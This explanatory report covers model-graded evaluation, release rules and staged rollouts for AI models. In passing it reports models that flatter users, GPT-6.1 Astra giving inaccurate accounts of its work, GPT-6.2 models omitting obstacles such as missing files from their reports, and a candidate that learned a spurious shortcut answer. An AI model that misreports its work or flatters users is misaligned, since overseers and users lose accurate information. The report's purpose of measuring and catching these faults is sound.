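A program can easily mark exact answers, but judging flattery and tone usually takes a person or a model grader. Model graders are much cheaper than people, but a company is likely to replace them when newer models appear, and that change alone can move the scores.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit, had 12 models grade the same student essays. The main set was 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, marked out of 1,000. The audit included five changes from an older grader to a newer one:

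| Change of grader | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance could explain, and they went in both directions. Checking how well each grader's scores correlate with human scores would not reveal them, because adding or subtracting the same number from every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 graders, although the harshest grader scored 219 points lower on average than the most lenient.

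Grading each essay several times doesn't help either. It makes a harsh grader's score more stable, but just as harsh.

Scoring the same essays with the old and new graders can reveal whether the new one scores consistently higher or lower. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. Calibrating each grader with 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points either way.

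Calibration does not make individual grades accurate. With a pass mark of 600, one of the cheaper graders wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human scores. Adjusting for its average harshness cut this to 10%, but the grader then wrongly passed another 16%. A gate with a fixed limit, such as at most 2% flattering replies, is exposed to such errors even if the average is right.

A change of grader can do more than move the average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, from October 2026, tested three pairs of graders on research proposals and found a different main problem in each:

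| Main change | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores moved up or down, mostly in the same order | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 became more lenient | Adjust the scores using the fixed set |
| Proposals changed places | Gemma 3 to 4 became harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Rescore everything, or keep the old grader |
| The grader stopped distinguishing between proposals | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 gave 93% of them the same score | Don't use the new grader |

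The new Mistral grader still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reports might not have noticed a problem. Its scores did not collapse in the same way on code reviews, which means a company has to check a grader on the material it will grade.

The study recommends about 200 gradings of fixed examples before switching graders. The company first checks whether the scores still spread out, then whether their order has changed more than it does when one grader repeats its work, and then whether the average has moved. The researchers set the thresholds for these checks after seeing much of their data. When they applied the same thresholds to two later pairs of graders, the checks indicated both times that the scores needed adjusting. A larger test confirmed this for one pair, but the researchers did not run one for the other.

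### Why agreement with people is not enough

Even a grader that never changes can favour one version over the other. Teams often measure a grader's agreement with people on a small sample and, if agreement is high, run ordinary statistical tests on the grader's scores. Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this can produce convincing false findings.

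In one example, six model graders and trained human raters scored the same 860 essays, written on four topics by students learning English. The graders' average scores agreed with the human scores at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level researchers commonly call substantial. In a standard test, the graders' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores did not (p = 0.47). The graders had been slightly too generous on one topic and slightly too harsh on another. Model graders could similarly score a candidate too high or too low if it has a new writing style.

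In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9. This happens because a grader with little random error produces small error bars, which make even a small bias look significant.

The remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human scores to estimate and remove the bias. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = grader's rate on all replies + average of (human score − grader's score) on the sample

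with a standard error of about √(s_g²/N + s_d²/n). Here s_g² is the variance of the grader's scores on all N replies, and s_d² is the variance of the human-minus-grader differences on the n replies that people scored.

Suppose a grader finds flattery in 10% of 1,000 replies from the current version and 7% of 1,000 from the candidate. The 3-point improvement has a standard error of 1.2 points, so it looks significant. People then score 200 random replies from each version and find that the grader missed flattery in 1% of the current version's replies but 5% of the candidate's, whose compliments are subtler. The corrected rates are 11% and 12%. The candidate now looks 1 point worse, but the standard error is 2.1 points, so the result is inconclusive.

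Arawjo's free tool, evalstats, applies this correction to nine common statistical tests. In the essay example, with people scoring 30 essays per topic, the corrected test no longer found a difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different random samples, it gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

The grader makes the human scores go further, but not by much unless it is very good. If ρ is the correlation between grader and human scores, n human scores are worth about

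n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

If the squared correlation between automated and human scores (ρ²) is 0.4, the minimum Arawjo recommends aiming for, then combining automated scores for 1,000 replies with human scores for 200 of them gives about the same precision as 294 human scores alone. If ρ² is below 0.2, the company may as well use only the human scores.

Arawjo suggests at least 30 human scores for each version being compared. That is too few for a rare fault. If 2% of replies are bad, a random sample of 30 contains none of them more than half the time, and then it can't be used to correct for the bad replies the grader misses. A company measuring a rare fault can have people read every reply the grader flags and a random sample of the rest, weighting the two groups by their true sizes. But if people read 300 unflagged replies and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all unflagged replies could still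 be faulty. That is as large as the difference the company wants to detect if it is trying to tell a 1% fault rate from a 2% one.

### A procedure for grading two versions

1. Write the definition and the marking guide, and have two people apply them independently to the same replies. If they often disagree, rewrite the definition before building a model grader.
2. Tune the grader on replies kept only for that purpose. Then freeze its exact version, prompt and settings, and save every reply it will grade.
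3. Keep a set of human-scored anchor replies that includes good ones, mild failures and serious failures in each important category. Use at least 20 to catch a large shift in the grader and 100 or more to catch a small one.
4. Rescore the anchors before each release, even if nobody has knowingly changed the grader. An outside provider can alter or withdraw a model, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's graders during the study.
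5. Grade the replies of the current version and the candidate together, in random order and without showing the grader which version wrote them. Do not reuse the current version's old scores, because an offset that affects both versions equally cancels only if the same grader scores both.
6. Have people score a random sample from each version, also without knowing which is which, and use it to correct the difference.
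7. If the company has to replace the grader, run the new one on the anchors first. If it passes, use it to regrade the saved replies from the current version and from any older version kept as a fixed reference.

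## Writing the release rule in advance

A company cannot decide whether to release a candidate from error bars alone. It also has to decide how large a gain is worth having and how large a loss is too much. If it waits until the results arrive, the people choosing these thresholds will know which ones would let the candidate through. The company should therefore write its release rule before testing. It needs the thresholds by then anyway, because they determine how many questions and prompts to collect.

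### A complete rule

This rule would suit the invented candidate. The numbers are examples, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

1. The rule covers one exact version of the candidate, with the system prompt and settings that users will get. If anyone changes the candidate after testing begins, the company repeats every test that the change could affect.
2. On the main benchmark, the candidate must score at least 3 points above the current version, and the 95% interval for the gain must lie above zero. A cut of at least a third in running costs can take the place of this gain.
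3. On every guardrail, the 95% interval must rule out a loss larger than the margin. The margin is 1 point for sycophancy and 2 points for coding, maths and accepting valid corrections. The company compares the candidate with both the current version and a fixed older one.
4. However the current version behaves, the 95% interval for the candidate's sycophancy rate must lie below 6% on prompts designed to elicit flattery. The candidate must not encourage self-harm in any of 3,000 test conversations.
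5. If a measured result is acceptable but its interval is too wide to pass, the company may add one further batch of data, of a size fixed beforehand. If the result is still unclear, the current version stays.
6. Any of three named expert testers may block the release on judgement alone, by describing the problem in writing with example conversations. The block lasts until the tester withdraws it or an executive overrides it, and the executive must wait at least a week.
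7. One named executive, who does not manage the team that built the candidate, may override any clause. Before the release, the executive signs a record of the clause, the result, the expected benefit and harm, any mitigation, and a date for checking what happened.

A candidate that is truly 3 points better will score below the 3-point threshold in clause 2 half the time. The company loses nothing by rejecting such a candidate if it chose 3 points as the gain at which it would be indifferent between the two versions. A candidate that is truly 5 points better would pass about 97% of the time in a test of 1,500 questions.

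Clause 5 gives a bad candidate two chances to pass. With a 95% interval, a candidate whose true loss is at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, so its total chance of passing is at most 5%.

Clause 4 sets absolute limits because comparing a candidate with the current version can carry the current version's faults forward, as happened when OpenAI compared HH with GG, which was already flattering. But if the limit is 6% flattering replies, the current version is at 9% and the candidate is at 7%, blocking the candidate leaves users with the worse model. In that case the executive should override the limit, and the record should include a deadline for getting below 6%.

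A tester's block has to be strong enough to stop a release like HH, but it should not let one person's taste hold up a good model forever. The week gives testers time to turn their unease into prompts and a failure rate, which the company can then judge under clause 3 or 4. If they cannot, the executive still has to decide, in writing. A week's delay would have lost only about a tenth of the benefit of a GPT-4o update, since OpenAI made about five major updates in a year and each lasted about ten weeks.

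Override records let the company later compare what the executive expected with what happened. If overridden releases usually turn out well, the margins are probably too strict.

### Applying it to the candidate

The company tests both versions for sycophancy on 1,000 prompts each. The current version flatters in 4% of its replies and the candidate in 7%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,000) = 0.010, or 1.0 points

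so the interval for the 3-point rise runs from 1 to 5 points. If the two versions were equally sycophantic, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in 1,000 tests.

| | Required | Measured (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | At least 3 points, interval above zero | +1.8 points (−1.8 to +5.4) | Not met |
| Rise in sycophancy | Interval rules out more than 1 point | +3.0 points (+1.0 to +5.0) | Fails |
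| Sycophancy rate | Interval below 6% | 7.0% (5.6% to 8.8%) | Fails |

The gain is within the noise and the loss is not, so the current version stays.

More benchmark questions might show that the gain is real, but the candidate would still fail on sycophancy, so the company should not pay for them. Running the sycophancy test first would have saved money. When a candidate has to pass every clause, stopping at the first failure is safe because it can never let a bad candidate through.

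The verdict does not depend much on the exact margin. With a 2-point margin the candidate would still fail, and with a 4-point margin the result would be unclear. It would need a margin of just over 5 points to pass, which would allow the sycophancy rate to more than double.

### The case for releasing it anyway

Significance thresholds are arguably the wrong tool for choosing between two models. If we had no reason to prefer either model beforehand, the hypothetical candidate has about an 83% chance of being better on questions like the benchmark's. If switching is also free and harmless, it makes no sense to reject the candidate for lack of significance, because that means keeping the version that is probably worse.

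*The Frontier Must Grow* gives an example that supports this argument. It describes a small language model that repeatedly trains on problems it has set itself. The system accepted any new version that fixed more test items than it broke. In one step, the new version fixed 25 items and broke 19, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.23). On a separate exam of 889 items, the same version gained 99 items and lost 55. A rule that required a significant gain on the test items would have rejected this improvement. *The Frontier Must Grow* also reports two accepted steps, in an earlier series of runs, whose gains were not confirmed on the exam. But the model had no users, so a mistake wasted only some computing time.

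A company replacing a public model has more to lose, and it also has a record of earlier releases to learn from. Suppose the true gains of its past candidates averaged zero, with a standard deviation τ of 1 point. Its best estimate of the new candidate's gain is then

measured gain × τ²/(τ² + SE²) = 1.8 × 1/(1 + 1.84²) = 0.4 points

and the chance that the candidate is better falls from 83% to 68%. The company should switch only if 0.4 points is worth more than the cost of switching.

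The cost of the rollout and of the rework for outside programmers is fairly easy to estimate, but harm that no test covers is harder to estimate. If a new version has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, and such a fault would do as much damage as a 20-point loss on the benchmark, the expected loss is 1 point. That is more than the estimated gain of 0.4 points, so the company should keep the current version even if it has measured no harm.

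The same formula gives the smallest measured gain that would justify a switch:

| Cost of switching, in benchmark points | One answer to each of 500 questions | Ten answers to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any gain | Any gain |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 4.4 points | 2.3 points |

The usual 5% significance threshold would require a gain of 3.6 points with one answer per question, or 2.2 points with ten. In this example, that is about right for a company whose switching cost is 0.8 to 1 point, too strict if the cost is lower, and too lenient if it is higher.

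The measured rise in sycophancy further weakens the case for release. Suppose that out of every 1,000 requests, 500 resemble the benchmark's questions and 100 invite flattery. If both results are taken at face value, the candidate would give nine more right answers and three more flattering replies. Scaling both down in the same way leaves about two more right answers and 1.5 more flattering replies. The company should release the candidate only if it thinks a flattering reply does less harm than about 1.4 wrong answers. That may be true when the model overpraises a poem, but it probably isn't when the model praises a ruinous business plan.

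Sometimes these drawbacks do not apply, and the objection is right. A company launching its first model has no current version to keep, so it should normally choose the higher-scoring of two finalists, even if the gap is tiny. The same is true for a company that has to withdraw its current version anyway, for example because of a security flaw. A company can also accept weak evidence for a prototype that only a few of its own staff will use.

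For a public release, the 5% and the 20 points are guesses, so the company should use such a calculation to set its thresholds before it sees the results, not to decide whether to release afterwards.

### What OpenAI has committed to

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch based on rough or qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to list known limitations even for small updates.

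These commitments address the mistake OpenAI had just made, but they set no margins and do not name anyone who can block a launch. The managers who overruled the testers in April 2025 could do so again by deciding that the evidence was too weak.

For severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, OpenAI is clearer about who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A company could use the same arrangement for flattery or misreported work. Leadership could still overrule the experts, so clause 7 requires a signed record.

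Later OpenAI documents extend the checks beyond a single launch decision. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

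OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. These kinds of evidence suit different clauses of a release rule. A fixed test gives a failure rate that a company can compare with a margin. An audit may find one alarming conversation without showing how common the problem is, so it is better suited to a clause that lets the company block a release on judgement.

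Official guidance helps with parts of the rule. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and a release rule should state which one its gain refers to. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework draws on the company's approach to the most serious risks. These are unlikely to include a 3-point rise in flattery, so a company will probably have to set its own limit on flattery.

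### GPT-6.2, a release with known losses

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Under the invented rule, the lower cost would satisfy clause 2 even if the 5.2-point gain were within the noise.

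OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding tool, that substantially reduce these omissions.

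By disclosing the losses, OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to tell users about known limitations, and people who read the announcement know to check for missing files. Rojas reports that the models also went into ChatGPT Work and the interface that outside developers use to build products. The mitigation is less complete than the disclosure because instructions in Codex do not protect people who use the models elsewhere. Clause 1 would require the company to test the model in each configuration that users will get, and every configuration would have to pass.

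Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave users inaccurate accounts of the work it had done. Leaving an obstacle out of such an account is a related fault. OpenAI may have had good reason to treat the two models differently, since the losses in GPT-6.2 may have been smaller and the instructions may have removed most of them. An outsider would need to know the margins to check that OpenAI applied the same standard both times.

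The launch also shows why a release rule should cover one exact version. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers praised Astra for finding problems other models had missed, but complained that the models got stuck in loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote confusing summaries. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had made substantial changes in the previous three or four days, which he believed some reviewers had missed. The changes may well have helped, but if reviewers were judging an older version, their praise and complaints are uncertain evidence about the version users received.

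Test settings also need to be chosen in advance, for the same reason. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum favours lucky scores, just as picking the best of several candidates does. With five equally good effort settings and the same 1.5-point standard error, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average, which is nearly all of the hypothetical candidate's gain.

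### A gate that counts broken tasks

Researchers have published more exact release rules for smaller systems. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) treats improving an agent as a series of software releases. It runs the current agent on a set of development tasks, and a language model that cannot see how the agent works describes the agent's failures. AgentDevel then builds one candidate version to fix the most common failures and compares it with the current agent task by task.

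Zhang's gate gives most weight to negative flips, the tasks that the candidate breaks. It also checks the hit rate, which reflects how far the fixes fall within the types of fault that the candidate was meant to address. These are five of the 11 decisions on StableToolBench, a test of tool use:

| Step | Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Broken, as a share of passing tasks | Hit rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
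| 2 | 30 | 5 | 0.7% | 78% | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | 4.0% | 41% | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | 2.1% | 52% | Rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.3% | 92% | Accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.4% | 67% | Rejected |

In step 3, the gate rejected a candidate that passed 14 more tasks overall, because it failed 28 that had worked before. A company whose customers rely on those 28 tasks might well reject it too.

Zhang deliberately sets no universal thresholds, however, and more than one rule fits the 11 decisions. A company could reproduce them all by rejecting any candidate that breaks more than 1% of passing tasks or lowers the total. It could also do so by rejecting any candidate with a hit rate below 70%. The two rules would lead to different decisions on a future candidate that fixed ten tasks and broke two, with a hit rate of 60%. A team that had not chosen a rule beforehand could pick whichever gave the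 answer it wanted.

The gate also doesn't account for chance. If the two versions in step 10 were equally good, a split at least as favourable as five fixes to two losses would occur 23% of the time.

To measure the gate's effect, Zhang ran the system with and without it on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites:

| | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on new tasks | 34.2% | 35.0% |
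| Development tasks broken | 18 (3.1%) | 95 (14.8%) |
| Bad releases | 0 | 4 |

The gate appears to prevent many regressions for a loss of 0.8 points. Even that loss may be noise, because the full system scored 35.5% on the same benchmark in the paper's main results, 1.3 points higher than in this comparison. The benefit is also less certain than it looks, because Zhang counted broken tasks on the development set, which the gate had used, and defined a bad release as one whose regressions exceeded a preset threshold. A gate that rejects large regressions is bound to do well on both measures. A count of broken tasks on the new set would be better evidence.

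### A loss limit without an error bar

The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* is closer to a complete rule, because it has fixed numbers. A candidate must pass four checks:

- It must beat the current version in a one-sided paired test at the 5% level, and solve at least as many tasks in total.
- Its accuracy on each earlier release's test questions may not drop by more than 5 points.
- Its accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks may not drop by more than 2 points.
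- When the real server runs it, at least 75% of up to eight repeated answers must match those from the earlier test.

A sensible default is to fail the candidate model on any check that nobody has run, since a team in a hurry might otherwise treat a missing result as a good one.

The 5-point limit applies to the measured drop, with no confidence bound. Suppose the test has 300 questions and the versions disagree on 17% of them, so the standard error is 2.4 points. The table compares this limit with a non-inferiority test that has the same margin and a one-sided 95% bound:

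| True loss | Chance of passing the measured limit | Chance of passing with a bound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 10% | 0.2% |
| 5 points | 50% | 5% |
| None | 98% | 68% |

The measured limit rarely blocks a harmless candidate, but it lets through half of those that are exactly 5 points worse, however many questions the test has. It is reasonable for a research system whose operators can easily go back to an earlier version. For a system used by the public, a bound and a larger test would be safer.

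The 2-point limit has the opposite problem when the test is small. On 40 questions, a net loss of one answer is 2.5 points, which is enough to fail the candidate. If two equally good versions got different results on four questions by chance, the new one would fail 31% of the time. The paper notes this problem, and its software now includes a 200-question set and an option to count net lost answers instead of points.

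Even a crude limit on losses can stop a very bad candidate. In one experiment, some of the training programs printed random numbers, so their "right" answers depended on one particular random number generator. A candidate trained on them went from 0 to 4 out of 4 on the skill it was practising, while its passes on all other skills fell from 35 to 20. It had begun to answer 97 whenever a program looked up the code of a string's first character. The candidate exceeded the limit on losses and was rejected, although a check of the target skill alone would have shown a perfect score.

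### A gate that its makers switched off

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Trace2Policy* whether their gate was worth having and decided it was not. They work at SF Express, a Chinese logistics company where auditors review disputes about who is liable for damaged parcels. A language model follows written rules to approve or reject each case and categorise it. Other models look for the causes of its errors and revise the rules.

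After each round of revisions, the gate reran 15 cases from the previous round and undid the changes if accuracy had fallen by more than 2%. Each case counted for 6.7 percentage points, so a net loss of even one case was enough to undo a revision. A harmless revision would fail a quarter of the time if chance changed the outcome of two cases, and half the time if chance changed one or three.

The researchers produced three sets of rules with the gate and three without, and tested them on 139 new cases with two models:

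| | With the gate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Approve or reject, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| Category, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 50.1% |
| Category, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 50.4% |

The gate was disabled for deployment because it made no clear difference to the decisions and lowered category accuracy by 4 to 5 points. Accuracy probably fell because the gate checked only whether the model approved and rejected the right cases, so one unlucky approval or rejection would have made it discard a revision that improved the categories.

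The loss in category accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.009 implies, because that test pools results from the same 139 cases and only three sets of rules of each kind. The paper is also inconsistent about what the team switched off. According to one note, the gate always stays on while the models revise the rules, but the experiment compares rules revised with and without it.

The same paper describes what happened when an experienced practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a simple four-rule decision tree without testing it first. Across five models, the new rules averaged 66.8% accuracy on 111 cases, compared with 78.9% for the old rules. The old rules had an advantage because the team had refined them on those cases, but they also did better on 40 new ones, by 75.1% to 67.5%. With the new rules, one model caught only 2 of the 31 cases it should have rejected. Zha and colleagues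 conclude that every policy change needs a regression gate, even though they disabled their own. A gate with 15 cases is too noisy to judge small revisions, but the remedy is to use more cases and to measure the categories too.

### What a gate costs

A gate with too little data blocks harmless candidates as well as harmful ones. Suppose a candidate has a 4% sycophancy rate, the same as the current version. With 1,000 prompts per version and a 1-point margin, it would pass the invented rule's first test only 21% of the time and fail 13% of the time. The result would be unclear the other 67% of the time. To give the candidate an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 6,000 prompts per version. If it can't run that many, it should widen the margin before testing and accept that it may release a slightly more sycophantic model.

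Whether the rule is worth its false alarms depends on how common harmful candidates are. Suppose one candidate in ten is harmful, and the whole rule blocks 95% of harmful candidates and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 100 candidates, it stops 9.5 harmful releases and 18 harmless ones. The rule is worth having if the damage from a harmful release is more than about 1.9 times the benefit of a harmless one. If only one candidate in 100 is harmful, the damage has to be more than about 21 times the benefit. The company should therefore save its strictest margins for faults that are fairly common or very damaging. Blocking a harmless candidate usually loses less than these figures suggest, because the release is often only delayed until the company has fixed the candidate or collected more data.

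Teams that use the same gate repeatedly may also learn to pass it without improving the model. Zhang's agent passed 78.5% of the WebArena tasks it had been developed on but only 34.2% of new ones. Differences in difficulty may explain some of that gap, but it is another reason for a separate team to hold the final prompts. Expert testers also help, because a team can't train a model on conversations the testers haven't thought of yet.

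The company can check whether its release rule is too strict by retesting some of the candidates it blocked, using larger samples, once the decision no longer matters. If most of them turn out to be harmless, it should collect more data or loosen the margins for the next release. It should not change the margins for a candidate whose results it has already seen.

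## Releasing in stages and catching what the tests missed

A release rule can only be used to assess a candidate as it stands before release. The model's behaviour also depends on the servers and software that run it, which engineers keep changing afterwards. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods when Claude got worse for some users although the trained models were not the cause. The first account covers problems with its servers in August and September 2025, and the second covers problems with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. Both times, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it.

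### Three changes to Claude Code

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that medium effort had done slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On April 7 the company reversed the change, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

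The second change, on March 26, was meant to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

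On April 16 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model. The same day, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and the company removed the line on April 20.

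What users experienced therefore depended on when they used the program:

| Dates in 2026 | Faults present |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort and deleted reasoning |
| April 7 to 9 | Deleted reasoning |
| April 10 to 15 | None of the three |
| April 16 to 20 | Length limit |

The checks failed for a different reason each time. Anthropic had measured the loss from lower effort but misjudged how much of it users would accept, which is a mistake about the margin. The bug that deleted reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and everyday use by staff because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

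The length limit passed because the tests were too narrow, and they may also have been too small. At the invented candidate's rate of disagreement, a 500-question test would detect a true 3-point loss only about 37% of the time. Running the same tests for more weeks does not help if they leave out the tasks on which the model got worse.

The 3% drop is also uncertain, because Anthropic gives no error bar and it comes from one evaluation among several. Across 20 evaluations with a standard error of 1.5 points each, the worst result would show a drop of about 2.8 points on average even if nothing had really changed. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic was still right not to wait for more evidence, since deleting a line from a prompt has little downside.

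### Three faults in the servers

The earlier faults were in the system that delivers Claude's answers. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on each. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the dates and models affected:

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
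| Servers produced very unlikely tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Servers dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5 | August 26 to September 4 |
| | Opus 3 (probably) | August 26 to September 12 |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for its upcoming support for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were mostly unaffected, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

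The second fault came from a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so someone asking a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was the hardest to find. A model picks each token at random from the more likely candidates, so the software first has to rank them. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first, so the most likely token sometimes dropped off the list. Anthropic had patched one version of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the patch, which had also been hiding a second bug. This bug was in the approximate method the software used to find the top tokens quickly. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many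 requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic already released changes to a small group first and ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer does not count mistakes that Claude corrected. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company relied on them too much. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the failures.

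The routing fault would barely have shown up even in a benchmark run through the public service. At the initial rate, about four of 500 single-request questions would have gone to the wrong servers, too few for the A/A test to detect even if the model failed all four.

### Why a partial fault looks like noise

Suppose a fault affects 3% of requests and cuts the model's success rate on them from 80% to 60%. The average success rate falls by

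0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points

from 80% to 79.4%. Someone who meets the fault gets twice as many failures as before, but a 0.6-point change is well within the usual variation of a benchmark score. To detect it with 80% power, a company would have to grade about 70,000 requests from each version. If the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, it would have to grade nearly a million.

Several partial faults at once are more confusing than one, because each affects a different group of users, causes different symptoms, and starts and ends on different dates. An engineer who found the cause of one complaint in April 2026 would have seen others continue after the fix, and could easily have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

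"Sticky" routing made the reports contradict each other even more in 2025. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the conversation tended to go there too. If 3% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 100 will typically get about three bad responses. If the fault keeps hitting the same users, three people in 100 get almost only bad responses and the other 97 see nothing wrong. The average is the same, but in the second case most people who try to check a complaint will find that the model works and say so.

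### Looking within the affected group

The remedy is to compare only the requests that the fault could have affected. In the example, grading about 80 of these requests from each version would be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 60%. If the company can pick them out from its logs, it doesn't have to grade any others.

Monitoring needs to record the features that might separate a broken request from a working one, such as the server, hardware, program version, conversation length and how long the session had been idle. It has to group conversations by what happened before the answer, because a group picked for its bad answers will contain bad answers whatever the cause.

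The groups also have to match. Suppose sessions resumed after an hour succeed 70% of the time even when the software works, because people tend to return to hard problems. An engineer who compared resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones on the new version would see a 10-point gap that looks like a fault but isn't. The fair comparison is between resumed sessions on the new version and those on the old one.

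Three kinds of hardware, five models and four products make 60 groups to check, and testing each at the 5% level would flag three by chance on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits this check because the aim is to find leads, which the company can then confirm on new data.

When nobody knows what triggers a fault, the company can look at how failures are spread among users. If each user sends 50 requests and 80% normally succeed, about one user in 400 will have 31 or fewer successes. If a fault keeps affecting the same 3% of users and lowers their success rate to 60%, that rises to about one in 45. The contrast would be less sharp in practice because some users send harder requests than others, but an increase in users with many failures can still reveal a fault that barely changes the average.

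### Releasing in stages

In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and increases the share in steps. Suppose a fault takes ten days to find. If everyone gets the new version on the first day, everyone is exposed to the fault for ten days. If 1% of users have it for three days, 10% for the next four and 50% for the last three, the exposure is 0.03 + 0.4 + 1.5, or about 1.9 days of full traffic, about a fifth as much. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because a fault can take longer to find when fewer people encounter it.

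The first group to get the new version should be a random sample of users, and the company should compare them with users still on the old version during the same days. Comparing this week with last week would mix the effect of the new version with the effects of anything else that changed between the two weeks. Each user should stay on one version throughout, and the analyst should treat each user's requests as one cluster.

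Changes that ship together are as hard to tell apart after release as they are in testing. Users who noticed worse code on April 16 might reasonably have blamed Opus 4.7, although a new line in the prompt arrived the same day. If Anthropic had randomly assigned users to the new model with or without that line, it could have separated the two effects.

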